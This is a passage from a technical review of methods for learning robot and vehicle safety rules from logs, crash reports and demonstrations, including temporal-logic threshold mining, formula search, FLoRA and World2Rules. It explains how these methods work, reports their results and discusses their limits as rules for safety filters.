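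Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, learn rules in the form of automata and LTL formulas. They limit the size of the rule and, within that limit, look for one that permits as little as possible. For automata, their program starts with the one-state automaton that accepts every sequence. It then searches for another automaton within the size limit that accepts all the safe traces but strictly fewer sequences overall, and repeats this until no such automaton exists. Several automata can meet these conditions, and the program returns just one of them. The result depends heavily on the size limit the engineer sets. With one state, the program can only return "everything is allowed", and with enough states it can return an automaton that accepts only the safe traces in the log. Roy and colleagues don't claim that their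 method finds the true rule, and they cite a 1967 proof by Gold that no learner can always identify such a rule exactly from positive examples.

Even with unsafe examples, a learner still needs an assumption about the rule. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) gives a formula that separates any safe traces from any unsafe ones. For each safe trace, the formula has one condition per unsafe trace that tells the two apart. It joins these conditions with "and", then joins the results for all the safe traces with "or". This formula nearly copies the log, so learners usually look for the smallest formula that separates the two sets, which assumes that the real rule is short. Learners that only set thresholds can instead choose the values that fit the safe traces most tightly.

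Chou and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the person demonstrating the task was close to optimal and that the learner knows both what that person was minimising and how the machine moves. If a driver steers the cart along a 12 m path when a 10 m path was physically possible, then the 10 m path must break some rule. The program generates many such shorter paths and treats them as unsafe examples, so nobody has to drive dangerously to provide them. It then searches for forbidden regions that touch every one of these paths and none of the demonstrated ones.

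The method also depends heavily on why the driver chose the route. If the driver took a longer route to talk to a colleague, the program will mark ordinary floor as forbidden. Chou and colleagues therefore allow the demonstration to be worse than the best path by up to a chosen fraction. With a fraction of 10%, a 12 m demonstration means that only paths shorter than 12/1.1, or about 10.9 m, count as unsafe.

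Many different forbidden regions may fit even good demonstrations. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) counts a state as safe or unsafe only if every rule that fits the demonstrations agrees on it, and leaves the remaining states undecided. Chou and colleagues can recover a region that is guaranteed to lie inside the true forbidden one. A filter that refuses only the states in this smaller region would accept every unsafe state outside it. A filter that also refuses undecided states avoids those false accepts but will often stop the robot unnecessarily. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) describes the region by a few parameters instead of a grid of cells, which made it possible to learn constraints for a seven-jointed arm and a quadrotor. Both studies test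 how well the method recovers a constraint, but neither tests a filter that enforces it.

### What earlier controllers never did

A log contains only the states that earlier controllers reached. If the old controller always slowed to 0.4 m/s near people, the log cannot show whether 0.6 m/s would have been safe. A new planner may constantly propose 0.6 m/s, and the filter must accept or reject these commands without data on them. Collecting more logs from the old controller would not provide that data.

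An existing filter widens the gap. If the cart already refuses commands above 0.5 m/s near people, its log of executed motion contains none, and a new learner cannot use that log to distinguish a planner that never proposed such commands from a filter that blocked them all. Engineers should therefore log refused commands too, although nobody will know what would have happened if the cart had executed them.

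Simulation can reach states that would be too risky to try on a real robot, but unsafe runs may still be scarce. Nesterini and colleagues randomised the starting positions in two driving tasks, and about 15% of the drives were unsafe in the car-following task and 5% in a task where the car had to avoid traffic cones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a safety rule when the data are this unbalanced. Two of the earlier methods they tested labelled every car-following drive safe and were still right on 83% of the test drives. One of these had learned the formula "true", which allows everything. On the cone task, the three earlier methods each reached 94% accuracy but caught at most 4% of the unsafe drives. The better of Nesterini and colleagues' two variants was 93% accurate and caught 96% of them. Part of the difference comes from a penalty in their method for any rule that misjudges more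 than 70% of either the safe or the unsafe drives.

### Crash reports as unsafe examples

Driving logs have the same shortage. Patrikar and colleagues point out that these logs pair each scene with the one action a careful driver chose and give no direct evidence about which other actions to avoid. The team used crash reports from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which describe real accidents in words.

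The crash reports and driving logs were in very different formats, so the researchers converted both into the same form. A language model rewrote each crash report from the point of view of one car, replacing labels such as "V1" and compass directions with phrases such as "the car in front". Another model captioned the video in the logs, which came from the public nuScenes dataset. Language models then turned each text into a small graph with separate entries for the road, the car, its action and the obstacles around it.

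To judge a proposed action, the system compares the current scene with the stored ones entry by entry and retrieves the closest matches. It passes these to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text. The model labels the action as unsafe, safe but not what a reasonable driver would do, or reasonable. Patrikar and colleagues used about 1,400 crash reports and tested the system on 1,275 human-labelled scene-action pairs, 425 for each label.

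| Cases given to the model | Reasonable actions it recognised | Unsafe actions it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24% | 72% |
| driving logs only | 27% | 68% |
| driving logs and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

With crash reports, the model classified far fewer reasonable actions as unsafe. It had misclassified 37% of them without any retrieved cases and 41% with driving logs alone. Patrikar and colleagues conclude that examples of real failures help the model identify the limits of acceptable driving.

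For a filter, though, the last column matters more. A filter that refused only the actions the model labelled unsafe would let through 28% of the unsafe actions when the model was given no retrieved cases, and 50% when it was given both logs and crash reports. Patrikar and colleagues found that many of these errors arose when the retrieved reports did not closely resemble the scene, and they suggest the model treated the lack of a matching crash as weak evidence of safety. They expect a larger collection of reports to reduce the problem but did not test this.

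A second version of the system proposes alternative actions, retrieves cases for each and then judges the original action. It still recognised 53% of the reasonable actions. The share of unsafe actions it called reasonable fell from 36% to 24%, which is still far too high for a filter.

The system also outputs a language model's verdicts rather than formal rules, and Patrikar and colleagues say it may be too slow for real-time use. Thresholds are also hard to learn from a written report. For example, "The car turned left into oncoming traffic" doesn't include the series of distances and speeds needed to learn the 2 m threshold in the cart's rule. Crash reports seem better suited to showing which situations a rule should cover.

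### Rules about things the robot cannot measure

A label can depend on facts that the robot won't have when it applies the rule. For example, a cart's rule may be about the true distance to a person, but the cart has only a sensor reading. If the reading is the same whether or not someone is crouching behind a pallet, no rule about the reading can separate the two cases. A car has the same problem if its rule depends on the type of road and it has no sensor to detect that.

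Nesterini and colleagues use the hand-written rule on true distance to label simulated drives, then learn STL formulas that predict those labels from quantities the car can observe. They regard rejecting every reading that could come from an unsafe situation as too conservative, because such a rule would reject most of what the robot observes. They learn ten short formulas for each task and add up their robustness values, so a formula counts for more when a drive passes or fails it by a wide margin. This gives a warning 100 steps before the end of the drive.

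In the car-following task, this method caught 53 of the 69 unsafe test drives on average, and 95% of its alarms were correct. In the cone task, it caught more of the unsafe drives, but only 81% of its alarms were correct. Shortening the warning to 50 steps made the predictions on the cone task perfect, but the researchers suspect that 50 steps may be too few to avoid the crash. They tested the formulas as monitors in simulation, with noise-free sensors, and no filter acted on the alarms.

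One of the learned formulas requires the number of black pixels in the camera image to stay below 38 from some point after step 321. This makes sense in the driving simulation, where dark objects on the road confused the car's vision and sometimes led it to crash. In a warehouse with black floor mats, a high count would not indicate the same danger. Even a short, readable formula over observable quantities can depend on the scenery in which it was learned.

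Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), by Kapoor and colleagues, replaces conditions on measured quantities with comparisons between images. A pretrained neural network turns each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar scenes get similar lists. An engineer supplies one or more reference images, for example of an open gripper next to an object. A predicate is true when the embedding of the current image is close enough to that of a reference image. The engineer combines predicates with "always", "eventually" and "until", as in LTL. In one example, the rule is that the arm must never grasp the object. The distances to the reference images in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth exceeds the threshold of 0.409, so the rule fails at that frame. The engineer still writes the rule by hand, and only the embedding and the threshold come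 from data.

Kapoor and colleagues set the threshold in two ways. In the first, they pick the value that best balances misses against false alarms on labelled runs. In the second, they use conformal prediction, which uses past errors to calculate a margin that holds with a chosen probability. For each labelled run, they take the largest distance among the frames in which the predicate was actually true, because a smaller threshold would miss the frame with that distance. With 40 runs and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 37th smallest of these distances. If a new run comes from the same conditions, the predicate will detect every true frame in it with at least 90% probability.

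This limits misses but not false alarms, so whether it helps depends on the predicate. It helps for "near an obstacle", but for "the way is clear", a looser threshold makes the filter accept more unsafe plans.

In a simple simulated driving task, the conformal threshold raised the share of frames detected for reaching a goal from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share for entering the zone around an obstacle from 94% to 92%. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, ETL with the balanced threshold had an average F1 score of 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two other embedding-based monitors. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. With the conformal threshold, ETL scored 0.789, about the same as the better of the other monitors.

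ETL averaged 0.813 on five tasks from real robot-arm recordings, while Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions about the images, averaged 0.390. ETL also got the order of the steps right in four of the five tasks. The labels in this test came from the gripper signal. Kapoor and colleagues ran ETL only as a monitor.

Kapoor and colleagues name two weaknesses of ETL. It works poorly when the embedding places different situations close together, as happened in the recording where it got the order wrong. Its predicates are also hard to explain. A warehouse manager can question a limit of 2 m, but she can't check a distance of 0.409 between two embeddings against anything on the warehouse floor.

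## Learning thresholds and rule structure from recorded signals

The easiest rule to learn is one whose form an engineer has already written, with blanks for the numbers. Parametric signal temporal logic (PSTL) is STL with such blanks, which it calls parameters. A scale parameter replaces a threshold in a predicate, and a time parameter replaces one end of a time window. For the cart, an engineer might write

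G (d ≥ 2 or v ≤ c)

with c as a scale parameter, or

G (d ≥ 2 or F[0,τ] (v ≤ c))

with τ as a time parameter as well. Filling in values, such as 0.5 for both, gives an ordinary STL formula that a monitor can check.

### Finding the tightest threshold

Suppose the log holds four safe runs in which the cart's peak speeds within 2 m of a person were 0.38, 0.42, 0.47 and 0.50 m/s. Three of the runs fail a limit of 0.40, two fail a limit of 0.45, and all four pass any limit of 0.50 or more. A run that passes at one value of the limit c also passes at every higher value. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, call such a template monotonic and use this property to speed up the search.

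Binary search starts with a limit that is too low, such as 0, and one that is surely high enough, such as 2 m/s, and tests the midpoint. All four runs pass at 1.0, so the program tries 0.5, where they still pass, then 0.25, where they fail. It keeps halving the interval between the highest failing limit and the lowest passing one. After eight tests that interval is narrower than 0.01 m/s, whereas trying every limit in steps of 0.01 would take about 200 tests. This example doesn't need a search, because the answer is the largest of the four peaks. Testing fewer values matters when a template has several parameters, because a grid with 200 values for each of three parameters has 8 million combinations.

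Raising c or τ loosens the cart's rule, but raising the distance threshold tightens it. Some templates are not monotonic, meaning that raising a parameter can either loosen or tighten the rule. If a rule requires at most c near people and at least c in the main aisle, very low and very high values of c both fail, and binary search can miss the passing values in between. Simple syntax checks identify many monotonic templates but not all, so Jin and colleagues also use a solver for logic and arithmetic to prove that a template is monotonic.

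A rule with two parameters usually has no single tightest version. The robustness example has four samples: 3.0 m at 1.2 m/s, 2.2 m at 0.9 m/s, 1.8 m at 0.6 m/s and 1.5 m at 0.4 m/s. If the slow zone covers distances below 1.8 m, the tightest speed limit is 0.4 m/s. For a zone of 2.2 m it is 0.6 m/s, and for 3.0 m it is 0.9 m/s. Each of these rules forbids something that another allows, so the engineer has to decide whether a wide zone or a low speed limit matters more. *Mining parametric temporal logic properties in model-based design for cyber-physical systems* (Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos) instead computes the ranges of parameter values for which a system breaks the rule.

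### What one record can do

A single faulty record can loosen a tight threshold, just as a mislabelled trace can. If a faulty speed sensor records a peak of 0.80 m/s in a fifth "safe" run, the learned limit rises to 0.80 m/s, no matter how many slower runs the log contains.

If an unsafe run peaks at 0.45 m/s, no single speed limit works, because the limit must be at least 0.50 to pass the four safe runs and below 0.45 to fail the unsafe one. Collecting more runs cannot change that. Either a label is wrong or the rule leaves out something important. Suppose the cart came within 0.6 m of someone in the unsafe run and never closer than 1 m in the safe ones. Adding the requirement G (d ≥ 1) would then separate them. But a requirement based on any other difference between the runs, such as the time of day, would work equally well, and we cannot tell from one unsafe run which difference mattered.

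### Scoring tightness when every run is safe

Robustness is a poor guide to thresholds when the log contains only safe runs, because a looser rule always scores at least as well. *TeLEx* (Jha, Tiwari and colleagues) gives the example of a car that must slow to a speed of α or less within 6 seconds of starting a turn. In the example trace, the car slows to 8 in that time. The robustness is 0 for α = 8, 2 for α = 10 and 992 for α = 1000, so a program that maximises robustness picks a limit so high that no car could exceed it.

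The obvious repair is to bring robustness as close to zero as possible. But then α = 7.99, which the trace violates, scores as well as 8.01, which it satisfies. The absolute value also has a sharp corner exactly at the best answer, where optimisers that follow the slope of a function work badly. Jha and colleagues therefore use a smooth score that is negative for a violation, peaks just inside the rule and falls towards zero as the rule gets looser. For a predicate with robustness r, the score is

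1 / (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

where β is a number of at least 1 that the engineer chooses. With β = 20, the score is about −0.7 at r = −0.05, 4.1 at r = 0.15 and 0.4 at r = 2. Jha and colleagues report that optimising this smooth score is 30 to 100 times faster than using earlier methods that ignore the slope.

The peak lies slightly above zero, near ln(β)/β for large β, which is 0.15 for β = 20. If the rule is "peak speed is at most c" and the highest recorded speed is 0.50 m/s, the best-scoring limit is about 0.65 m/s. If the log gives speeds in cm/s, the same β leaves a margin of only 0.15 cm/s. A larger β shrinks the margin but makes the calculation less numerically stable, so engineers should choose the units and β together.

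The optimiser can also fail outright. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) tested TeLEx on 20 paths around an obstacle in a corridor, ten on each side, using three templates: limits on x, one box that bounds x and y, and two boxes with a learned time for switching from the first to the second. None of the 20 paths satisfied the formula that TeLEx returned for the third template. Running an ordinary monitor on the training traces catches this error and takes almost no compute. No optimiser can fix the single-box template, because any box that contains the paths on both sides also contains the obstacle between them.

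### Searching a simulator for counterexamples

A log may simply not contain the run that would break a learned rule. Where engineers have a simulator, they can look for that run. The method of Jin and colleagues takes a template and a simulation model and repeats three steps:

1. Find the tightest parameter values that every trace so far satisfies.
2. Search the simulator's inputs for a run that breaks the resulting rule, using robustness to guide the search towards a violation.
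3. If the search finds such a run, add it to the traces and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop and return the rule.

Their running example is a model of a car with an automatic transmission. An engineer wants the engine to stay below 4,500 rpm and the car below 120 mph, but a simulated run exceeds both limits. To learn by how much the requirement fails, the engineer replaces the two numbers with parameters and uses the loop to find limits that the model stays within. For the cart, the loop might start at 0.50 m/s, find a simulated run that reaches 0.62, raise the limit to 0.62 and search again. When the loop stops, the search has failed to find a violation, but one may still exist.

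The learned rule describes what the machine does, which may not be what it should do. The loop loosens the rule after every counterexample, even a dangerous one. To learn a rule for a filter, someone has to judge each counterexample first and loosen the rule only if the run was acceptable. Jin and colleagues also made use of dangerous counterexamples. They mined rules from three engine and transmission models, and their search exposed a bug in a prototype diesel engine controller, which a designer confirmed. They used the rules to check designs and did not enforce them with a filter.

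### Learning the form of the rule

When the form of the rule is unknown, a program has to choose the operators and how they nest, as well as the numerical values. Four families of methods do this.

| Method | Input | Search step | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | safe and unsafe traces of true-or-false predicates | ask whether any formula of size n fits all traces, then try n + 1 | a smallest formula that fits | the smallest formula is not the intended one |
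| Decision tree | safe and unsafe traces | pick the short formula that best splits the traces, then repeat on each part | a sequence of yes-or-no tests | later branches rest on very few traces |
| Genetic programming | traces and a scoring function | mix and alter the best formulas found so far | the best-scoring formula found | a better formula may exist, and another run may find a different one |
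| Differentiable rules | traces and predicates | adjust weights on candidate operators by following the slope of a score | a rule built from the heaviest operators | the rule is trivial, or differs from the model that produced it |

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, learn LTL formulas with a satisfiability solver, which searches for true-or-false values that meet a set of logical conditions. They represent each formula as a graph with n nodes, one for each operator or predicate. Some variables describe the formula, for example that node 3 is an "or" and node 2 is one of its inputs. Others record whether each part of the formula holds at each step of each trace. The solver finds values for all the variables exactly when some formula of size n accepts every safe trace and rejects every unsafe one. Increasing n from 1 until the solver succeeds therefore gives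 a smallest formula.

That formula can still be wrong. Suppose the cart's log has two traces of two steps each. In the safe one, the cart is fast while nobody is near, then slow near a person. In the unsafe one, it is fast at both steps, and a person is near at the second. The intended rule, G (near → slow), has size 4. But F slow ("the cart is slow at some point") and X slow ("the cart is slow at the next step") also separate the two traces, and each has size 2. The solver may return either, and a filter that enforced F slow would let the cart speed past someone as long as it slowed down later. Adding a safe trace in which nobody is ever near and the cart stays fast rules out both short formulas.

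A solver that must fit every trace must also fit the traces that contain errors. Neider and Roy's survey describes extensions for noisy samples, and one common remedy is to let the learner misclassify a small fraction of the traces. Allowing one error in five traces would let the learner ignore the cart's faulty 0.80 m/s record. But with four safe runs and one unsafe run, the same allowance would also let it ignore the only unsafe run.

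A decision tree builds a rule one test at a time, and its tests can be STL formulas with thresholds. Given the four safe cart runs and the unsafe one at 0.45 m/s, a tree that can test both speed and distance would choose G (d ≥ 1) first, because that test alone separates the safe runs from the unsafe one. It would then stop, so the rule would contain no speed limit. Trees trained to classify traces use only differences between the safe and unsafe examples, so they omit any requirement that all the examples meet.

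Genetic programming keeps a population of formulas, scores each one on the traces, and produces new formulas by swapping parts between high-scoring ones or changing an operator or a number. Pigozzi, Medvet and Nenzi applied it to road traffic data. The method can change structure and thresholds in the same step and does not need a smooth scoring function, but it cannot guarantee that the formula it finds is the shortest or best.

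### FLoRA: learned rules for choosing driving plans

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns rules that rank a self-driving car's plans. It starts from 63 predicates about the traffic situation and 20 about the plan, such as whether the plan keeps the car's acceleration comfortable. A language model helped write these predicates, and people checked them. Each predicate returns a number between −1 and 1 whose sign indicates whether the predicate is true.

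A network with three kinds of layer combines the predicates. The first kind applies "always", "eventually" or neither to each predicate. The second joins predicates in pairs with "and" or "or" and can negate each one, and the third joins all the pairs into one formula. During training, the network blends the options at each choice according to their weights, so the score changes smoothly with the weights. After training, a program keeps the option with the largest weight at each choice and simplifies the result into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the plan must do this". These rules can give different results from the trained network on some plans, because they replace each blend with a single option.

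Xiong and colleagues trained the network to give high scores to human driving from nuPlan, a public collection. The training data contained only good driving, so the network could have learned a trivial rule that allows everything. To prevent this, the program slightly tightens every threshold and shifts some weight from "or" to "and" after each training step. In tests on car-following scenes, every learned rule was trivial when either adjustment was switched off. With the chosen settings, none of the rules were trivial, but training took 37 passes through the data instead of 11.

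Three of the learned rules show what the method can find:

- The car always stays in the drivable area.
- If the time to a possible collision stays safe, the plan must stay comfortable, which leaves the car free to brake hard in an emergency.
- If the car exceeds the speed limit, it must be overtaking.

The last rule describes how the drivers behaved, which may differ from what the law requires. In scenes with little overtaking, it was sometimes reduced to a simple speed limit.

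The thresholds were less consistent. Over five training runs, the learned limit on acceleration to the right averaged 0.95, close to the 0.98 from an earlier user study, but the standard deviation was 0.51. Xiong and colleagues attribute such variation to differences between driving environments, such as narrow streets in Boston and wide ones in Las Vegas. A filter using the limit from one run could therefore reject plans that a filter using the limit from another run would accept.

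In simulated tests of the rules, a planner proposed 15 plans at a time, and the car followed the one with the highest score. The comparison included hand-written expert rules and a neural network without readable rules. The score, from 0 to 1, combines safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort.

| Test | Expert rules | Neural network | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes, other cars replay the log | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
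| All scenes, other cars react | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Near pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, replay | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Near pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, reactive | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

When other cars replayed the log, the learned rules scored higher than the expert rules in five of nine scene types, tied in two and scored lower in two. When other cars reacted, the learned rules scored higher in six, tied in two and scored lower only in scenes near vulnerable road users. Raising the number of proposed plans from 3 to 15 improved the overall score by 0.11 with replayed cars and 0.14 with reactive ones, compared with 0.02 from replacing expert rules with learned ones. Learned rules helped more with a weaker planner, scoring 0.89 against 0.83 for expert rules.

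These results show that learned rules can rank plans about as well as good hand-written ones. They are weaker evidence about filtering, because the system always picks the best of the proposed plans, even if all 15 are bad, and the combined score does not show how many collisions the rules prevented. In training and testing, the rules also used the other cars' next four seconds of movement from the log, which a real car would have to predict.

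FLoRA's language also lacks "until", which Xiong and colleagues leave out because they say that "F B and G (A or B)" can replace "A until B". The replacement is stricter, since it also requires A or B at every step after B first holds. For example, a cart following the rule "stand still until an operator resets you" could drive off after the reset, but under the replacement it could move only while someone was resetting it.

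### How hard the search is

*Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2023) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether some LTL formula up to a given size accepts all the safe traces and rejects all the unsafe ones. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm solves every case of this problem in polynomial time.

The result applies to the worst case when searching for small formulas. It doesn't mean that checking a learned rule is slow, and it doesn't apply to finding a single monotonic threshold in a fixed template. Building the long formula mentioned earlier, which nearly copies the log, isn't hard either. Learning happens before the robot runs, so a search that takes an hour may be acceptable.

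In practice, the size of the rule limits what can be learned. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) measured how long it takes to find a rule and exclude every alternative up to a maximum size. For rules of size 7 and alternatives up to size 8, listing all the candidates took 9 seconds on average and using a solver took 22. With alternatives up to size 9, listing took 70 seconds and used 3.4 GB of memory. Only two of eight solver runs finished within ten minutes at size 9, and none did at size 10. In all 16 of these longer runs, the solver had already found the right rule and spent the remaining time excluding alternatives. The cart's rule, G (near → slow), is easily small enough to learn this way, but a rule with several exceptions may not be.

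### Learning from logs with wrong values

Allowing some wrong labels does not help much if the traces themselves are wrong. A sensor fault might make "slow" false at one step of a run in which the cart was slow throughout. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) replace each recorded trace with the group of all traces that differ from it in at most k true-or-false values. The learner then looks for a small formula that correctly classifies at least one trace in each group, though it may fail to do so for a limited fraction of the groups.

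The groups grow quickly as more errors are allowed. For a trace of 100 steps with three predicates, there are 301 possible traces with at most one wrong value and 45,151 with at most two. The learner can also choose any trace in a group, so more formulas fit the data.

Fahim and colleagues tested the method on an air-conditioning system with a known rule: whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. They corrupted the traces in four ways and required the learned rule to mention occupancy and air conditioning. In three of the four cases, the learner returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the rule and omits the heat condition. This formula holds even if the air conditioning never switches on. A simpler learner with the same requirement found the same formula in one case.

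They then tried six common rule patterns. In some cases the method kept more of the true structure than the simpler learners did, but it did not return the true rule in any of the ten tests across both sets. For "x never happens", it returned "x does not happen at the first step". Fahim and colleagues call the results preliminary. Both errors would be serious in a filter. The cart's rule in reverse is "whenever the cart is slow, a person is near", which would let the cart drive fast near people and forbid it to slow down anywhere else.

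### Asking a person about the traces that matter

When several rules fit the log, more of the same data may not separate them, but asking a person a well-chosen question can. Roy and Huang's program keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the labels so far. It picks two, constructs a trace on which they disagree and asks a person whether that behaviour is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two, along with any other formulas that misclassify the trace. For the cart's candidates F slow and G (near → slow), the program could describe a cart that drives fast past a person and then slows down. If the person rejects this behaviour, the program can eliminate F slow without any cart having to drive that way.

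In one of their examples, a robot picks up and delivers objects, and the intended rule is that a delivery must follow each pickup before the next pickup. Another candidate rule requires only that some delivery comes after each pickup. To distinguish the two, the program shows the user the sequence pickup, pickup, deliver, which the user rejects. The program found the intended rule after 16 labelled traces when the user also gave a hint in words, and after 20 without the hint.

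Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 rules, 20 with arbitrary traces and 16 in small simulated worlds such as a taxi game. When the program compared all remaining candidate formulas, it identified every rule. It needed an average of 16.2 labelled traces, including the ten it started with, for the rules with arbitrary traces, and 12.5 for those in the simulated worlds. The candidate lists contained up to 5.1 million formulas.

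Checking only the three highest-ranked rivals before stopping was much less reliable. In the simulated worlds, success fell from 80 of 80 runs to between 40 and 64, depending on how the program ranked the rivals. Random testing missed most of these failures. Running 300 random tests on each of 135 wrong rules exposed only 21 of them, because the behaviour that would have revealed the error rarely occurred by chance.

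Correct natural-language hints reduced the number of labelled traces by 10% to 16% when the program used them to narrow the search. Wrong hints used this way cut the success rate to between 54% and 74%, even when the program compared all the remaining candidates. Wrong hints did no harm in those full comparisons when the program used them only to decide which candidates to compare first.

In all these tests, a program that knew the true rule and never made a mistake answered the questions in place of a person. A real operator will sometimes misjudge a trace, and because the learner deletes every formula that disagrees with an answer, one wrong answer can permanently delete the correct rule. Roy and Huang leave human users and noisy answers to future work. They also gave the learner the size of the rule to within one. The method works on true-or-false events, so someone must define terms such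 as "near" (within 2 m, for example) before the questions begin.

A rule that the program identifies in a simulated world may also be correct only in that world. In the taxi game, "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up, then deliver" are equivalent because a delivery is impossible without a pickup. Similarly, two cart rules may give the same result for every run possible in one warehouse, but different results for some runs after a wall is moved.

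### Inferring what was forbidden from what an expert avoided

Expert behaviour can also reveal a rule without any questions. If an expert passes up a profitable shortcut, the learner assumes that something forbade it, as in the work of Chou and colleagues. Baert, Leroux and Simoens, in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, use this assumption to produce a readable rule in four steps:

1. Train a neural network to compress and reconstruct the states that experts visited. It will reconstruct unfamiliar states badly.
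2. Use reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error, to find the best way to do the task in a model with no constraints.
3. Mark the states on that unconstrained route that the first network reconstructs badly. They are attractive, yet experts don't go there, so they serve as unsafe examples.
4. Train a second network, built from "and" and "or" layers, to separate these states from the others, and read a rule from it.

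The test used a simulated agent that had to cross a square area from the bottom left to the top right while part of it was closed off. The learned rule marked positions with x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 as forbidden. This region and the true one had an intersection over union (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) of 0.86.

The result depends on how well the experts obey. Baert and colleagues mixed in agents that ignored the constraint and took the shortcut.

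| Agents that ignored the constraint | Learned forbidden region | Overlap with the true region |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% | x < 11 and y > 6.2 | 0.81 |
| 20% | x < 10 and y > 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | x < 10 and y > 13.8 | 0.40 |

They consider the method effective with up to 20% violators, although the overlap had already dropped noticeably by then. At 20%, the learned region had grown, so a filter would have refused safe positions. At 30%, it had shrunk to a strip at the top, so a filter would have let the agent into much of the closed area. The experts in this test were trained software agents, the rule used only two coordinates, and no filter enforced it.

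Like Chou and colleagues' method, this one can fail if the learner misjudges what the expert was trying to achieve. It also finds only prohibitions that kept the expert from a better option. Suppose carts must stay out of the battery room, but going through it has never been worthwhile for any job. The unconstrained route also avoids the room, so the program marks nothing in it as unsafe. If the warehouse later moves its loading dock and the shortest route crosses the battery room, a filter with the learned rule will let the cart in.

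## Learning rules from incident reports and with neural networks

Accident reports can supply unsafe examples that robot logs lack, but a language model first has to convert the text into facts, and some of those facts will be wrong. In other designs, a neural network also generates the rules, so its mistakes can enter the filter unless a later check removes them.

### Inductive logic programming

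Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns first-order clauses from background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. The background knowledge is a list of facts such as near(cart1, ann). The learned rule must cover the positive examples and none of the negative ones. When the rule defines danger, the unsafe cases are the positive examples. An engineer also specifies a bias, which sets the predicates a clause may use and how long it may be.

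Suppose a warehouse has records of four encounters between a cart C and a person P. Here exposed(C, P) means that no fence stands between them.

| Encounter | near(C, P) | fast(C) | exposed(C, P) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | unsafe |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | safe |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | safe |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | safe |

A clause with one condition covers too much. For example, "unsafe(C, P) if near(C, P)" covers encounters 2 and 4 as well as 1. Any two conditions together still cover one safe encounter. Only the clause with all three covers encounter 1 alone:

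unsafe(C, P) if near(C, P) and fast(C) and exposed(C, P).

The learner can find this clause without trying every combination, because adding a condition never makes a clause cover more cases. Once "near and fast" has wrongly covered encounter 4, the learner can skip "near" and "fast" on their own, since each covers at least as much. If a clause misses an unsafe encounter, adding conditions won't make it cover that encounter. Popper, an ILP solver by Cropper and Morel, uses failed candidates to rule out others like this.

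Suppose a slow cart reverses into someone who is not behind a fence. This accident has the same values as encounter 2 on all three predicates, so no clause can cover one and exclude the other. If an engineer added the predicate reversing(C), the learner could return a second clause, and the filter would raise an alarm whenever either clause applied. But the shortest second clause is "unsafe(C, P) if reversing(C)", which forbids all reversing. The learner would add near(C, P) only if the records also included a cart that reversed safely with nobody near.

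### World2Rules and the runway

World2Rules, by Wang and colleagues, uses ILP to learn when two aircraft on an airport's surface are in danger of colliding. The unsafe examples come from accident and incident reports in a US Federal Aviation Administration database, and the safe ones from Amelia-48, a collection of recorded airport traffic. The two sources describe unrelated events, so nobody has to find a safe counterpart for each accident.

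A language model reads each report together with the airport's runway numbers and layout. It lists the aircraft, vehicles and runways involved and writes the relations between them as facts. For routine traffic, a program draws the recorded tracks on an image of the airport with labelled runways. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then extracts the facts from that image.

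Both models must use a fixed list of 13 predicates chosen by experts. Three only mark the examples and the collision. Seven describe what an aircraft is doing, such as landing on a runway or crossing it, and three describe pairs of runways. None expresses speed, distance, time or a controller's permission. The learned rules therefore cannot forbid crossing a runway without permission, although Wang and colleagues name deviations from controllers' instructions as a possible cause of catastrophic accidents.

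With the variables renamed, one of the learned rules is

collision(A, B) if landing_runway(B, R) and same_runway(S, R) and holding_on_runway(A, S).

It means that A and B are in danger if B is landing on a runway while A is standing on it. The predicate same_runway is probably there because a runway has a different number in each direction. B might be landing on 31L while A stands on 13R, which is the same strip of tarmac. Another learned rule omits this link:

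collision(A, B) if landing_runway(B, R) and cross_runway(A, R).

This rule applies only if both facts use the same name for the runway. It also ignores timing, so it may raise an alarm when A crosses safely behind an aircraft that has already passed.

### Four levels of checking

Wang and colleagues expect some of the extracted facts to be wrong, so World2Rules checks the evidence at four levels:

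1. **Each extraction.** A program checks that the facts have the right form and make sense together. If they don't, the model tries again, and after three failed attempts the program discards the record.
2. **Each pair.** The program pairs one accident report with one routine scene. It discards the pair unless Popper finds a rule that covers the report's unsafe examples and excludes the scene's safe ones.
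3. **All pairs together.** The program adds the surviving pairs one at a time, starting with the oldest report. After each addition, Popper learns a new rule set, which must classify every accepted example correctly. If Popper fails, the program removes examples from the newest pair until it succeeds, or discards the whole pair.
4. **Each rule.** The program counts the unsafe examples that each final rule covers. It deletes any rule that covers less than 20% as many as the rule with the widest coverage.

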